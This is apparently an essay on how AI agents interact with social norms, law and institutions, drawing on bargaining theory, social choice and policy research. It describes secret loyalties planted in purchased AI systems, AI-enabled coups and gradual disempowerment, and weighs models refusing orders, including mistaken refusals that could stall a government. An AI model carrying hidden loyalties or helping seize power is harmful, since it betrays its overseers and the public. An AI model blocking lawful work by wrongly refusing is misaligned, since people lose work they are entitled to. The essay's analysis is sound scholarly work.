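Here *x*ₘ is the arrangement the shortcut leads to, Δ*u*ᵢ is what person *i* gains compared with not cooperating, and *C* is the computing, time and questions required. Nash's bargaining rule maximises the product of these gains. An agent should use a rule in familiar cases with little at stake and simulate bargaining in unusual cases with more at stake.

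Suppose the flat is worth 10 points to either woman. The landlord's current practice gives Ines an 80% chance of getting it and Ruth 20%, and he gains 6. The product of the three gains is 6 × 8 × 2 = 96. If he had to give the women equal chances and gained only 5, the product would be 5 × 5 × 5 = 125, so the parties would agree on equal treatment. But if he disliked equal treatment so much that he gained only 3 from it, the product would be 75, and they would agree on the current practice, so a strong enough prejudice would justify unequal treatment. Levine and colleagues could avoid this by adopting Scanlon's test of what nobody could reasonably reject, which they mention as an alternative, but someone would then have to judge whether the landlord's preference is reasonable.

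The formula also needs a common scale. Nash's rule picks the same arrangement whatever units we use, but once we subtract a cost, the units can change the result. If we counted Ruth's gains in units a tenth as large, the product would grow tenfold and costly bargaining would look more worthwhile.

Levine and colleagues tested language models on 240 dilemmas for AI agents. In half of them, the best result for everyone required breaking a common rule, such as opening a protected file whose owner was out of reach. Models that reasoned from rules got many of these cases wrong. Models that simulated a negotiation got nearly all of them right but used the most computation, and models that first chose between the two methods fell in between. But Levine and colleagues wrote the answers themselves, based on what bargaining would produce, so the test shows that models can apply the bargaining theory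 but not whether the theory is right.

A narrower standard is the agent's role. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that an AI assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant, instead of satisfying all its user's preferences or following every human norm. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, apply a similar idea to relationships. A chatbot that won't discuss a user's loneliness fails as a mental health screener, but may behave properly as a maths tutor. Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues (2025) report in *The need for an empirical research program regarding human–AI relational norms* that a representative sample of Americans expected a lot of care between siblings but little hierarchy or keeping track of favours, and that such expectations predicted people's moral judgments better than kinship or closeness did.

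The best argument for following the norms of a role is that they contain detailed guidance that people have already tested. A good letting agent presents her client well, keeps the client's secrets and doesn't lie to landlords. But roles can be as unjust as local conventions. From 1924 to 1950, the code of ethics of the American estate agents' association told members not to bring people into a neighbourhood if their race or nationality would lower property values. An estate agent who turned Ruth away then would have met her profession's standards. Human roles may also fit AI systems badly. Reinecke and colleagues ask, for example, what it would mean to care for a companion that has no needs.

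Unlike professional custom, law is public, and courts can settle its meaning for people of every community. In *Law-Following AI*, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should design agents used in high-stakes settings, such as government, to refuse to break important laws, even for their principals. Human subordinates sometimes obstruct an official by refusing illegal orders, and perfectly obedient agents would remove that obstacle.

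But law can be unjust. In Alabama in 1955, a law-following agent would have helped bus companies segregate their passengers. O'Keefe and colleagues limit the problem by concentrating on core parts of constitutional and criminal law, but somebody has to choose those parts. Law also leaves gaps. The American Fair Housing Act of 1968 forbids most landlords to choose tenants by race, religion or national origin. It largely exempts some small buildings whose owners live in them, although an older law still forbids racial discrimination there. Because such laws bind landlords, they don't usually stop an applicant from mentioning her family.

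The four standards give roughly these answers about what the assistants may do.

| | Mention Ines's family | Leave out Ruth's surname | Invent a grandmother for Ruth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Local conventions | Yes | Probably not | No |
| What everyone would agree to | Probably not | Yes | No |
| The role of an assistant | Yes | Yes | No |
| Law | Usually | Usually | Depends on the law of fraud |

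If every applicant from the favoured group mentions their family, as Ines's assistant does for her, a landlord can infer that applicants who don't are outside the group. Leaving out Ruth's surname then no longer protects her, even though both assistants' choices seem harmless when each message is considered alone. Asking what would happen if everyone acted the same way reveals this problem, which checking whether each message is honest, loyal and legal would miss.

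### When may an agent depart from a norm?

A departure from a norm is easiest to justify when everyone the norm protects would agree to it. Levine and colleagues imagine a town that forbids noise after 10 p.m. If all the neighbours have accepted an invitation to a New Year's Eve party and consented to the noise, an agent that knows this has good reason to allow an exception. The landlords' custom is different because it protects nobody whose consent an agent might lack, except perhaps landlords who want to keep favouring their own group. Whether an assistant may depart from it depends on whether the custom deserves respect and who would be worse off if the assistant did.

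An assistant can refuse to take part in an unjust norm, evade it or oppose it openly. Leaving out Ruth's surname evades the norm. Openly opposing it by reporting the landlords to a housing authority might help future applicants more, but Ruth could lose the flat. Rawls thought that people who break a law in protest should do so publicly and accept the legal consequences, which shows others that they are sincere. An AI agent can't go to prison, and Ruth would bear the consequences of its protest, so it should ask her first.

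Ruth's permission isn't enough when other people would be harmed. If her assistant invents a grandmother and the landlord finds out, he may stop believing honest applicants. Ines's permission doesn't settle her case either, because Ruth is the one harmed. Yet an assistant aligned only with Ines will mention her family if she wants it to. To prevent this, a developer or legislator would have to limit what principals can make their agents do.

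Levine and colleagues call an agent with such limits "reasonably steerable". It follows its principal's preferences, but can't severely harm other people or stop their agents from achieving their goals. The second limit is too strict if taken literally, since Ruth's assistant couldn't take any flat that another applicant wanted. It must mean that agents can't unfairly stop each other from achieving their goals, so we still need to know what counts as unfair.

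Norms can also conflict. Suppose a landlord asks Ruth's AI assistant where her family comes from. Honesty is a reason to answer truthfully and privacy is a reason not to answer, while people in the area may consider the question friendly. The assistant can often satisfy both honesty and privacy by politely declining to answer. If the landlord insists, it helps to consider what each norm is for. Honesty protects him from tenants who can't pay, so the assistant should tell the truth about Ruth's income, but her ancestry has no bearing on whether she can pay.

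Some philosophers would allow a lie to someone who has no right to the answer, whereas Immanuel Kant rejected even a lie to a murderer asking where his victim is hiding. An AI assistant has an extra reason to be strict about lying. If a popular assistant lies to landlords about a tenant's grandmother, they learn to distrust everyone who uses it, including on matters such as rent, whereas the same lie from one tenant would teach them to distrust only her.

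### Millions of copies of one agent

Leibo and colleagues describe norms as changing partly through small experiments, in which a community tries something new and others copy it if it works. One person acting alone usually can't change how strangers treat each other, but a company whose assistant has millions of users may be able to, either by keeping its agents as they are or by changing them all at once.

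The landlords' custom could become fixed without anyone wanting it to. Suppose Ruth's assistant learns from past lettings that people like her rarely succeed in the district, and saves her time by searching elsewhere. This helps a single applicant, but if every assistant does it, nobody like Ruth will apply. Even if half the landlords changed their minds over the next five years, the records would still show no lettings to outsiders.

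Assistants might also hold back people's values directly. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, represent a user's values by *V*, her assistant's record of those values by *M*, and the values that would suit current conditions best by *E*. These change as follows:

$$\dot V=\alpha(M-V)+w(E-V),\qquad \dot M=\lambda(V-M)$$

The user learns from experience at rate *w*, but the assistant also pulls her towards its record of her past with strength α. It updates that record at rate λ. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", but it measures the assistant's influence on the user, and a goal-aligned agent might have a lot of influence or only a little.

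If conditions change at a steady speed *v*, the assistant's record falls behind the user by *v*/λ. The assistant therefore pulls her back by α*v*/λ, and she ends up behind conditions by

$$\frac{v}{w}\left(1+\frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)$$

Without an assistant, she would be behind by only *v*/*w*. In the standard setting, α and λ are both 0.1, and the assistant doubles that gap. If α is 0.4, the gap is five times what it would be without the assistant, but updating the record four times as fast brings it back to double. In simulations of a sudden large change, people strongly influenced by their assistants remained badly adapted. They also kept using the assistants, which still matched their outdated values.

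The model uses no human data, and it assumes that there is a best set of values for people to catch up with, though Tomašev and colleagues don't claim that these values are morally right. If conditions came to reward discrimination, the same delay would protect Ruth. Faster updating isn't a complete remedy, because an assistant that closely follows its user's values will adopt her new prejudices as readily as it drops her old ones. Edelman and colleagues make the related point that a model that records only what people prefer makes society's rejection of slavery look like an arbitrary shift, because it leaves out the reasons behind the change.

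The opposite danger is that a company changes a custom without people's consent. If the company behind the most popular assistant decided that no first message would include a surname, the landlords' custom might collapse within months, which Ruth would welcome. But the company could just as easily end a custom that a neighbourhood values, such as offering empty flats first to people who look after elderly residents. In a 2009 experiment by Bicchieri and Erte Xiao, participants divided money after learning what others had done and what others thought was right. When the two conflicted, participants tended to follow what others had done. So if agents visibly stopped following a custom, people might give it up too, even if they still approved of it.

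The company could announce changes in advance, try them in a few places and let communities choose different defaults. These steps would preserve some of the variety that Leibo and colleagues value and give people time to object. They wouldn't show that the company had the right to make the change, since that may require a vote or public deliberation. But doing nothing would also influence the custom, because the company's agents have to put something in the first message.

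### Can an agent make a promise?

Suppose Ruth's assistant promises a landlord that she will take his flat, and he turns other applicants away. The next day, the assistant finds her a better flat. If the assistant is only Ruth's means of dealing with the landlord, the promise was hers, much as a contract that an employee signs with authority binds her employer. Responsibility then rests with someone who can pay damages, feel ashamed and give different instructions next time. But Ruth may not have known about the promise. Earp and colleagues point out that relationships with AI are "layered", because the provider shapes them too. An overnight update could make the assistant more likely to break its promises.

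Communities could instead hold the agent itself answerable in some respects. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (Mossakowski and Grass, 2026) discusses a proposal by Leibo and others to divide personhood into separate rights and duties, so that a community could let an agent be a party to contracts without giving it a right not to be shut down. O'Keefe and colleagues would impose legal duties directly on agents. Ruth's assistant might control a deposit that it loses if it breaks a promise. But Ruth could then use the assistant to avoid responsibility herself, so the landlord should also be able to claim from her or the provider if the deposit is too small.

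An agent can be answerable in this way without being committed to a norm. Mossakowski and Grass draw on Kant to argue that current systems act in accordance with duty but not for the sake of duty. Proof of goal alignment wouldn't change this, since an agent that keeps its promises only because its principal wants it to has no commitment of its own to keeping them.

Bicchieri's account requires less than Kant's, since people can follow a norm just to avoid disapproval. They must still care about something that other people's expectations can affect. An opinion piece in the newspaper Mint suggests that AI agents don't meet even this requirement, because they seek nobody's regard. It proposes giving each agent a permanent record of its conduct, so that a bad reputation would limit its opportunities. For a perfectly aligned agent, however, losing opportunities matters only if it harms the principal.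 The record would give Ruth a reason to want promises kept, and the assistant would keep them for that reason.

The philosopher P. F. Strawson argued in "Freedom and Resentment" (1962) that we resent people for the ill will or indifference they show us. If the assistant has no will of its own, the landlord should resent Ruth if she approved of breaking the promise, or the provider if it sold an assistant that makes promises carelessly.

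Whether agents are parties to norms also affects what people can learn from agents' behavior. A landlord who receives 200 messages that begin with the applicant's family background may conclude that people expect him to care about it. If AI assistants wrote all 200 using the same default setting, he has learned very little about what the applicants approve of.

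## What happens to institutions when AI does the work people did in them?

A landlord who receives 200 messages written by AI assistants can't tell which applicants made an effort. Larger institutions also depend on side effects of people doing the work themselves. A government that needs workers has a reason to keep them healthy, and a general who needs soldiers has to give orders they will carry out. A planning office can read every objection because writing one takes an evening, which limits how many arrive. If AI agents take over the work, these side effects may disappear even if every agent does exactly what its principal wants.

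### When a government no longer needs its workers

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes two ways people control institutions. They do so explicitly, through actions such as voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because economies and states can't function unless people take part and so have to take some account of what people want. For example, workers can strike, and taxpayers can leave or hide their income. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken both kinds of control as it replaces human labour and thinking.

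Suppose a government raises 80 of its 100 units of revenue from taxes on wages. Its schools cost 10 and make wages a quarter higher than they would otherwise be, so they bring in 16 of the 80. Even a finance minister who cared only about revenue would keep them open. Then AI takes over most jobs. Wage taxes fall to 10, and taxes on data centres make up the difference. The schools now bring in 2 and still cost 10. Parents can still vote for schools, but the minister no longer has a financial reason to agree with them. A strike by every worker would also cost the government only a tenth of its revenue, instead of four fifths.

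No agent has to be misaligned for this to happen. The minister's AI adviser reports the figures correctly, and the companies' agents do the work they were bought to do. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that losses of influence reinforce each other, since companies with more money can shape politics and culture, which in turn shape the economy. They think people could permanently lose control of the systems they live under without any AI seizing power.

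Their closest historical comparison is the rentier state, which lives on income from something like oil and depends less on its citizens' work and taxes. Political scientists disagree about how much harm this does. Haber and Menaldo argued in 2011 that reliance on oil and minerals doesn't make countries less democratic in the long run. Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the harm appears from about 1980, after many governments had taken over revenue that used to go to foreign oil companies. If they are right, it matters a great deal who receives the income from automation. Norway has remained a stable democracy since it found oil, but its citizens had secured their explicit control before then, while the state still needed their work and taxes.

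*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stopped halfway, some workers might become more powerful. For example, if only fifty technicians could keep the power stations running, they would have more leverage than 50,000 clerks ever had.

Citizens might also keep their influence by owning shares in the automated economy. Income from the shares would replace their wages, but a government that doesn't need their consent could tax the shares away. Aligned agents could warn citizens of this danger. The warning would be most useful early, while wages still brought in 80 and voters could demand, for example, a constitutional right to a share of the revenue. Later, the agents might give the same advice to people who could no longer act on it.

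### When orders no longer need people to carry them out

In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to take power, but the KGB's Alpha Group declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. Kulveit and colleagues mention that security forces might refuse orders, which limits a state's power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, makes this possibility central. Seizing power has always required the cooperation of many people, who can refuse, resign or leak the plan. A small group with sufficiently capable AI could seize power without them.

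Davidson and colleagues describe several ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that openly obey him alone. Someone inside an AI company could build a secret loyalty into systems that a government later buys. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan, develop weapons or break into computers.

A simple calculation shows how much the number of people matters. Suppose an illegal order has to pass through 50 officials, any one of whom can stop it, and each has a 5% chance of refusing. The chance that all of them go along is

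$$0.95^{50}\approx 0.08$$

If obedient AI agents replace 45 of the officials, the chance that nobody refuses rises to 0.95⁵, or about 77%, even though each of the remaining five is still 5% likely to refuse. Real officials don't decide independently. One refusal may encourage others, or it may deter them if the person who refused goes to prison. In 1989, the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, and other commanders went in without him.

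Proof of goal alignment helps a head of state replace his officials with AI, because he can be certain that the replacements will obey. A secret loyalty is a harder case, because the system betrays the government that bought it while perfectly serving the person who planted the loyalty. A proof that the system pursues its principal's goals would protect the government only if the principal in the proof was the government.

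Köbis and colleagues' experiments suggest that machines are less likely than people to refuse an order to cheat. But the order in those experiments was to misreport a die roll, and today's models might well obey that order yet refuse a much more serious one, such as an order to arrest the members of a parliament. Even then, a model can refuse only because its developer allowed for it.

### Should a company's model refuse in people's place?

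The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 asks Claude to think of itself as one of the many hands that illegitimate seizures of power have traditionally needed, and to refuse to help with them, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. Claude should refuse even if the request comes from Anthropic. To judge whether power is legitimate, the constitution suggests asking whether those who seek it use a fair process, whether courts, elections or a free press can hold them to account, and whether they act openly.

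A model that follows this rule isn't perfectly goal-aligned with its user, since it will sometimes decline to pursue the user's goal. The rule is meant to have this effect, because there may be nobody else left to refuse.

But if the 45 AI agents in the example are copies of one model that all decide the same way, they add one possible refusal, not 45. The model would have to refuse about 90% of the time to bring the chance of success back down to 8%. If three independent models shared the posts, each would have to refuse only about 54% of the time. It would therefore be safer for a government to use several developers' models, though models trained on similar text by similar methods may make the same mistakes.

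Copies of a model also share its mistaken refusals. If an official mistakes a lawful emergency order for a coup, a colleague can overrule or replace them, but a model that makes the same mistake could stop a whole ministry. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) object more generally, in *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies*, that when governments run on a company's models, the company's rules determine which requests the models refuse and which views they treat as reasonable. Part of the authority to set norms then moves from elected officials to the few people who write the rules. This applies to the developer's own government as well as to foreign ones.

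There are practical limits too. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models but allows specialised ones that work differently. People planning a coup would presumably ask for a specialised model. A company can also rewrite its constitution, or a government can order it to.

It is still better to sell models that would refuse to help with a coup. In flagrant cases, such as cancelling an election or arresting judges, a model's refusal is a sensible last resort, and few people would call it an imposition of the company's values. Refusal is harder to defend in more disputable cases. When a president and a court disagree about who has exceeded their powers, citizens have good reason not to want a software company's reading of the constitution to decide the matter. Keeping people in the posts where an order could be stopped would avoid this problem, but it would make government slower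 and more expensive.

### When it costs nothing to write to the authorities

Writing an appeal or a comment on a proposed law used to take time. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that this keeps the number of submissions within what officials can read. Submissions can overwhelm officials even without AI. After the 2020 American election, activists sent local election offices so many requests for records that Maricopa County in Arizona had to move staff from running elections to finding documents. With AI, one person can produce thousands of different, plausible submissions for almost nothing, and many agencies must by law consider what they receive.

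An agency could use software to filter out generated submissions, but some would still get through and some genuine ones would be rejected. Suppose 1,000 citizens write to an agency and somebody generates another 9,000 letters. A filter that catches 95% of the generated letters and wrongly rejects 5% of the genuine ones would let through 950 real letters and 450 fakes. Nearly a third of what officials read would still be fake, and the filter would reject letters from 50 citizens, one of whom might have used AI to correct her spelling. Fees or complicated forms would also reduce the number of submissions, but Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues expect them to shut out mainly the people with the least money and time.

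They work mostly from the mechanism and offer no measurements of overload by AI. Other people have measured parts of it:

- **Research grants.** The US National Institutes of Health reported in July 2025 that some scientists had submitted more than 40 applications in a single round, apparently with the help of AI. It limited each scientist to six a year.
- **Peer review.** Nature reported in November 2025 that the company Pangram Labs had screened 19,490 papers and 75,800 reviews submitted to ICLR, a large AI conference. It classified 21% of the reviews as entirely written by AI, but only 1% of the papers. Pangram sells software for detecting AI text, and the figures depend on that software being accurate.
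- **Public consultation.** The air quality regulator for greater Los Angeles received over 20,000 comments against proposed limits on gas heaters through a campaign platform that uses AI, according to the Los Angeles Times. Staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, and at least three said they hadn't written. The board rejected the limits by seven votes to five in June 2025. Nobody knows whether the comments changed the result.

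The peer review figures suggest, surprisingly, that reviewers had automated more of their work than the researchers whose papers they were checking. Törnberg explains that both groups are under pressure because academic careers reward writing papers more than reviewing them. Peer review coped because papers took months to write and researchers felt obliged to review in return. AI removes most of that delay without making researchers feel more obliged to review.

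Readers could also judge writing partly by the effort it seemed to have taken. In *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (2025), Kusumegi and colleagues estimated that researchers who started using language models posted 36–60% more manuscripts, depending on the online archive. Complex writing used to go with better papers, but among manuscripts written with AI, it went with worse ones. Galdin and Silbert found something similar in *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), a study of cover letters on a website for freelancers. Before AI, a letter tailored to a job was a sign that the applicant was serious. When they simulated a market in which employers could learn nothing from letters, the most able fifth of workers were hired 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. This suggests that an abundance of good letters can harm good applicants even if an employer has time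 to read them all.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues assume that the AI systems in their argument are aligned with human values as well as with their users' intentions. The assumption about human values is doubtful, because an agent that cared about everyone affected might decide not to send an agency the thousandth version of the same complaint. But their argument only needs agents to be aligned with their users' intentions. If 10,000 citizens each ask an agent to send one honest letter they would never have written themselves, every agent can be loyal and truthful, and the agency will still have 10,000 letters to read.

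### Discretion and dissent

In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, the law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2025) call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions" such as courts, universities and the press. They argue that an institution lasts because people learn its work from each other, accept its rules, and sometimes object to them. In a review for Jotwell, Paul Horwitz (2026) sets out their three charges against AI. The first is that it undermines expertise, because people who hand over their thinking don't acquire the skill or pass it on. The second is that it short-circuits decisions by removing the points at which somebody might have stopped to reflect or disagree. The third is that it isolates people, who then lose the habit of working with others under shared rules.

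Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when software replaces officials' discretion, although it used simple arithmetic and not AI in the modern sense. To find people who had been overpaid welfare, it spread their annual income evenly over the year. Suppose a student earned $1,300 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Her average was $650 a fortnight, so the software inferred that she had been earning $650 while she claimed to earn nothing, and she was billed for the supposed overpayment. Officials used to investigate such discrepancies before demanding money. Under Robodebt, she had to prove the software wrong, perhaps with payslips that were years old. The scheme sent false debts to over 400,000 people. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) recounts that a Royal Commission called it a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither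 fair nor legal", and that public trust in the agencies that ran it fell sharply.

Robodebt is a good example of harm without misalignment, because the software did what the government wanted. According to Hendrix (2026), in *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*, Hartzog and Silbey think AI usually erodes institutions while working exactly as intended. But Robodebt also complicates their view, because the institution ignored human dissent. A compliance officer named Colleen Taylor noticed the problem and told her superiors, yet the scheme continued for years.

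Disagreement has a measurable value when errors are independent. If three judges each decide correctly 80% of the time, the majority will be right in 89.6% of cases. If all three rely on the same AI assistant, which is also right 80% of the time, they will be unanimous in every case but right in only 80%. An observer who took unanimity as a sign of confidence would think the court had improved. The assistant would have to be right at least 89.6% of the time to make up for the lost independence. It may well reach that level, but then the judges would have little practice in noticing its remaining errors.

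Someone harmed by such an error also needs a way to contest it. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues give several reasons why AI makes this difficult. A court can cross-examine an official about her reasons, but nobody can yet reliably check whether the reasons a model gives are the ones that produced its answer. Software can also make millions more decisions than appeal bodies can review, and trade secrets may prevent reviewers from seeing how it works. A proof of alignment would help make explanations reliable if the agency wanted truthful ones, but it wouldn't increase the number of appeal judges. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) proposes that safety reviewers directly assess whether an AI system improves or degrades an institution's ability to correct its errors.

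### Compared with what?

Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, replied to Hartzog and Silbey in January 2026. He objects that they compare AI with idealised institutions rather than with institutions as they are. For someone who can't afford a lawyer, the alternative to an imperfect chatbot is no help at all, not a competent lawyer. Perlman wants us to weigh the benefits and harms of particular uses. He disclosed that Claude had helped him a great deal in drafting the reply.

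Horwitz thinks the objection partly misses Hartzog and Silbey's point, which is about how institutions sustain themselves rather than how well they perform on a given day. As he reads them, they consider the possible loss too large and irreversible for ordinary cost-benefit analysis. But he doubts that AI started the decline. Trust in institutions and commitment to their rules were falling long before, and he compares AI to an accelerant on a house that was already burning. If he is right, removing AI would not stop the decline.

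The same AI technology can improve a peer review or replace it, depending on whether a person still has to make the judgement. In a randomised trial on about 20,000 reviews at ICLR in 2025, Thakkar and colleagues used AI software to point out vague or mistaken comments to reviewers. Of the reviewers who received suggestions, 27% revised their reviews, and readers who didn't know which version was which found the revised ones more informative.

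Institutions can also change their rules, as the National Institutes of Health did within months. Its limit of six applications doesn't affect most scientists. Törnberg suggests that journals for AI-written research could require credits for submissions, which authors would earn by reviewing. He admits that people might earn them with superficial reviews, so somebody would have to check the reviews. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that institutions may have only years to adapt to AI, whereas they had decades to adapt to the printing press. They are responding to a more optimistic view, associated with the economist Friedrich Hayek, that societies adapt without a plan, as they did then. Großmann agrees with those who call AI a "normal technology" whose effects people and institutions will mediate, but adds that institutions adapt to incentives as well as to dangers, which can create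 new risks. For example, an overloaded agency might answer fewer people.

Institutions adapt most easily when they want to solve the problem and have the power to solve it. A funding agency wants good applications and can limit the number submitted. A government that no longer needs its citizens' labour, or its soldiers' consent, may not see this as a problem. The argument that institutions will adapt is therefore much more reassuring about overload than about citizens losing leverage or soldiers losing the power to refuse.

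Aligned agents could help by warning their principals. A ministry's agent could tell the minister that a scheme would bill innocent people, and it would never be too frightened or too busy to do so. But the minister might already know. Colleen Taylor could also have gone to a journalist or resigned in public, whereas an agent that did such things against its principal's wishes would not be goal-aligned.

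### Which human roles are worth keeping?

We value many roles only for what they produce. Few people would want clerks to add up columns of figures by hand if a computer did it better. But institutions don't always measure what a role produces. Edelman and colleagues observe that schools come under pressure to raise test scores, while the aim of bringing up creative or well-rounded citizens goes unstated. If software replaced teachers and raised the scores, a ministry might conclude that nothing had been lost. Jonker argues that people learn to cooperate at work, which is another unmeasured product.

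Other roles matter because the people in them could stop working. This is true of soldiers, and of workers whose labour gives them leverage. Ceremonial jobs can't preserve that value, because a minister can ignore officials who refuse to work if the ministry runs just as well without them.

To find out whether a role is worth keeping for its own sake, we have to imagine that nothing else would be lost without it. Suppose a woman appeals against the refusal of her disability benefit. A panel of three people could hear her in nine months, or a program could decide tomorrow just as accurately, with reasons she could understand and a right of further appeal. Suppose also that society has found other ways to train judges and restrain governments. Anyone who still objects to the program must think that a person the state turns down is owed a hearing by another person.

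When a court punishes a man, his fellow citizens are holding him responsible, and arguably they ought to do that themselves. The argument is harder to make for a benefit claim, where the claimant may care mainly about paying her rent. Researchers could ask claimants whether they prefer a hearing with a person, but if such a hearing matters only because it leaves them more satisfied, a friendlier program might satisfy them too. If a claimant is owed a hearing with a person, she must be owed it even if she feels no better afterwards.

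Whoever makes that claim also has to consider the other people in the queue, who wait longer because of her hearing. The program could grant the clear cases at once and leave every refusal to the panel, which would then have fewer cases and could hear everyone before turning them down. This works only if the panel has time to listen. An official who has to confirm 2,000 of the program's refusals in an eight-hour day has about 14 seconds for each, which is too little for a hearing, even if a person signs the letter.

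## Who has the right to decide these questions?

A claimant gets a hearing only if whoever writes the agency's rules provides for one. Similarly, a patient's chance of an appointment depends on whoever writes the clinic's booking rule. An obvious suggestion is to let the patients vote on that rule. Suppose the 300 patients form three groups of 100. The first group has fast AI assistants and wants first come, first served. The second is sicker and wants appointments to go by need. The third thinks a lottery is fairest and likes booking by need least, because its members don't want software asking about their symptoms.

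| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patients with fast assistants | First come | Need | Lottery |
| Sicker patients | Need | Lottery | First come |
| Patients who value privacy | Lottery | First come | Need |

First come beats need, need beats the lottery, and the lottery beats first come, each by 200 votes to 100. Whichever rule the clinic adopts, two thirds of its patients would prefer the same alternative. If patients vote in two rounds and start with first come and need, first come wins and then loses to the lottery. If they start with need and the lottery, need wins and then loses to first come. The rule held back until the second round always wins, so whoever sets the order of voting decides the result.

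### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no way of combining rankings avoids every difficulty of this kind. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, set out what he asked of a method when there are at least three options:

1. It works whatever rankings people have.
2. It ranks all the options for the group, and does so consistently. If A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C.
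3. How the group ranks two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
4. If everybody prefers A to B, the group ranks A above B.

Only a dictatorship, in which one person's preferences prevail whatever the others want, meets all four conditions. Majority voting on each pair of options fails because the group can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Other methods avoid the circle, but their results differ from one another. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 ballots, which we can imagine a committee of patients casting.

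| Members | Ranking |
| --- | --- |
| 4 | First come, need, lottery |
| 4 | First come, lottery, need |
| 9 | Need, lottery, first come |
| 4 | Lottery, first come, need |
| 2 | Lottery, need, first come |

The Borda count gives an option 2 points for each first place and 1 for each second place. The lottery wins with 25 points, against 24 for need and 20 for first come. Instant runoff removes the option with the fewest first places, which is the lottery, and first come then beats need by 12 to 11. The ranked pairs method ignores the narrowest majority in the circle, that same 12 to 11, and need wins. So each booking rule wins under one of the three methods.

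The Borda count violates Arrow's condition about pairs. If the clinic removed "first come, first served" from the ballot, need would beat the lottery by 13 to 10, although nobody had changed their mind.

According to Conitzer and colleagues, the usual lesson of Arrow's theorem is to relax the condition about pairs and let other options have some influence on how a group ranks two options. The theorem doesn't rule out reasonable group decisions or require an AI developer to act as dictator. But once the condition is relaxed, it matters who chooses the method and who decides what goes on the ballot, and the theorem doesn't settle who should do either.

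In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) suggests that Arrow's theorem may not apply to AI systems because it depends on two constraints that may not hold for them. One is that we can't compare the strength of different people's preferences. The other is that people must have no reason to misreport their preferences. This second constraint belongs to a related theorem by Gibbard and Satterthwaite, not to Arrow's. If we could compare strengths, we could apply the utilitarian rule, but patients would then have a reason to exaggerate their preferences, as they might exaggerate their symptoms. People would also have to agree on a scale, which Alma and Beth had trouble doing with a crate of vegetables.

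Eckersley is more worried about impossibility theorems from population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people live. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that any complete ranking of populations violates at least one of several principles that seem very hard to give up. One of these forbids preferring a huge population with lives barely worth living to a smaller, very happy one. Even a single person who accepted all the principles would contradict herself, so this problem doesn't come from disagreement between people.

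Eckersley therefore proposes that AI systems treat some comparisons as undecided. He proves that leaving one comparison undecided isn't enough. Under the booking rules, a system that ranks first come above need and need above the lottery must also rank first come above the lottery, so it can't leave only that pair undecided. At least two of the three comparisons must stay undecided. He lists several options for an undecided agent, such as waiting, choosing at random or asking a human supervisor, but finds none of them ideal. Asking a supervisor also requires somebody to decide who the supervisor should be.

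### Votes that nobody announced

Developers already combine people's preferences when they train language models on human ratings. Typically, raters choose the better of two answers, and the developer fits a reward model, a program that scores answers, to their choices. Further training then makes the language model more likely to give high-scoring answers. Halpern, Micha and colleagues explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) that with unlimited data and no restriction on the scores, the standard method ranks answers exactly as a Borda count would, by how likely a random rater is to prefer each answer to a random alternative.

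This favours answers that most raters find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. That may suit a model used by everyone, but the raters didn't choose it and probably don't know about it. Many developers also replace a split judgement with the majority's before fitting the scores. This changes the voting method to the Copeland rule, which counts how many head-to-head contests each answer wins. In the clinic's circle, every booking rule would win one contest, so they would all tie.

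Near-duplicates can change the result of a Borda count. Suppose someone adds a reworded version of the need rule to the committee's ballot, and every member ranks it just below the original. First place is now worth 3 points, and need beats the lottery 47 to 35, although the lottery won before. Language models often produce many paraphrases of the same answer, so Halpern and colleagues warn that training can reward an answer partly for how many versions of it appeared. Real reward models are more complicated than a Borda count, but a developer who picks the raters and the answers has a good deal of influence over the outcome.

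### A good rule and the right to impose it

Suppose the company behind the most popular assistant limits every patient to one booking. The rule helps patients because it gets them out of the dilemma in which everybody books twice, but that does not settle whether the company had the right to impose it.

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, asks what power is used for, how it is used, and who uses it. He defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they can't do the same in return. Power is open to three objections even when it is used for a good purpose: it puts people at risk of wrongful interference, makes them less than equal to whoever holds it, and reduces their say in the terms on which they live together.

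Whether the company uses its power properly depends on whether the booking limit has clear bounds, patients know about it in advance, and the company treats similar cases alike. Patients should be able to see the reasons for a decision against them and challenge it, and somebody should be able to replace the people in charge if they misuse their position. For Lazar, whether the company is the right body to set the limit depends on whether the people subject to the limit have authorised the company to set it. He rejects the view that competence alone gives someone the right to rule. For example, a stranger who would manage your savings better than you do has no right to take them over.

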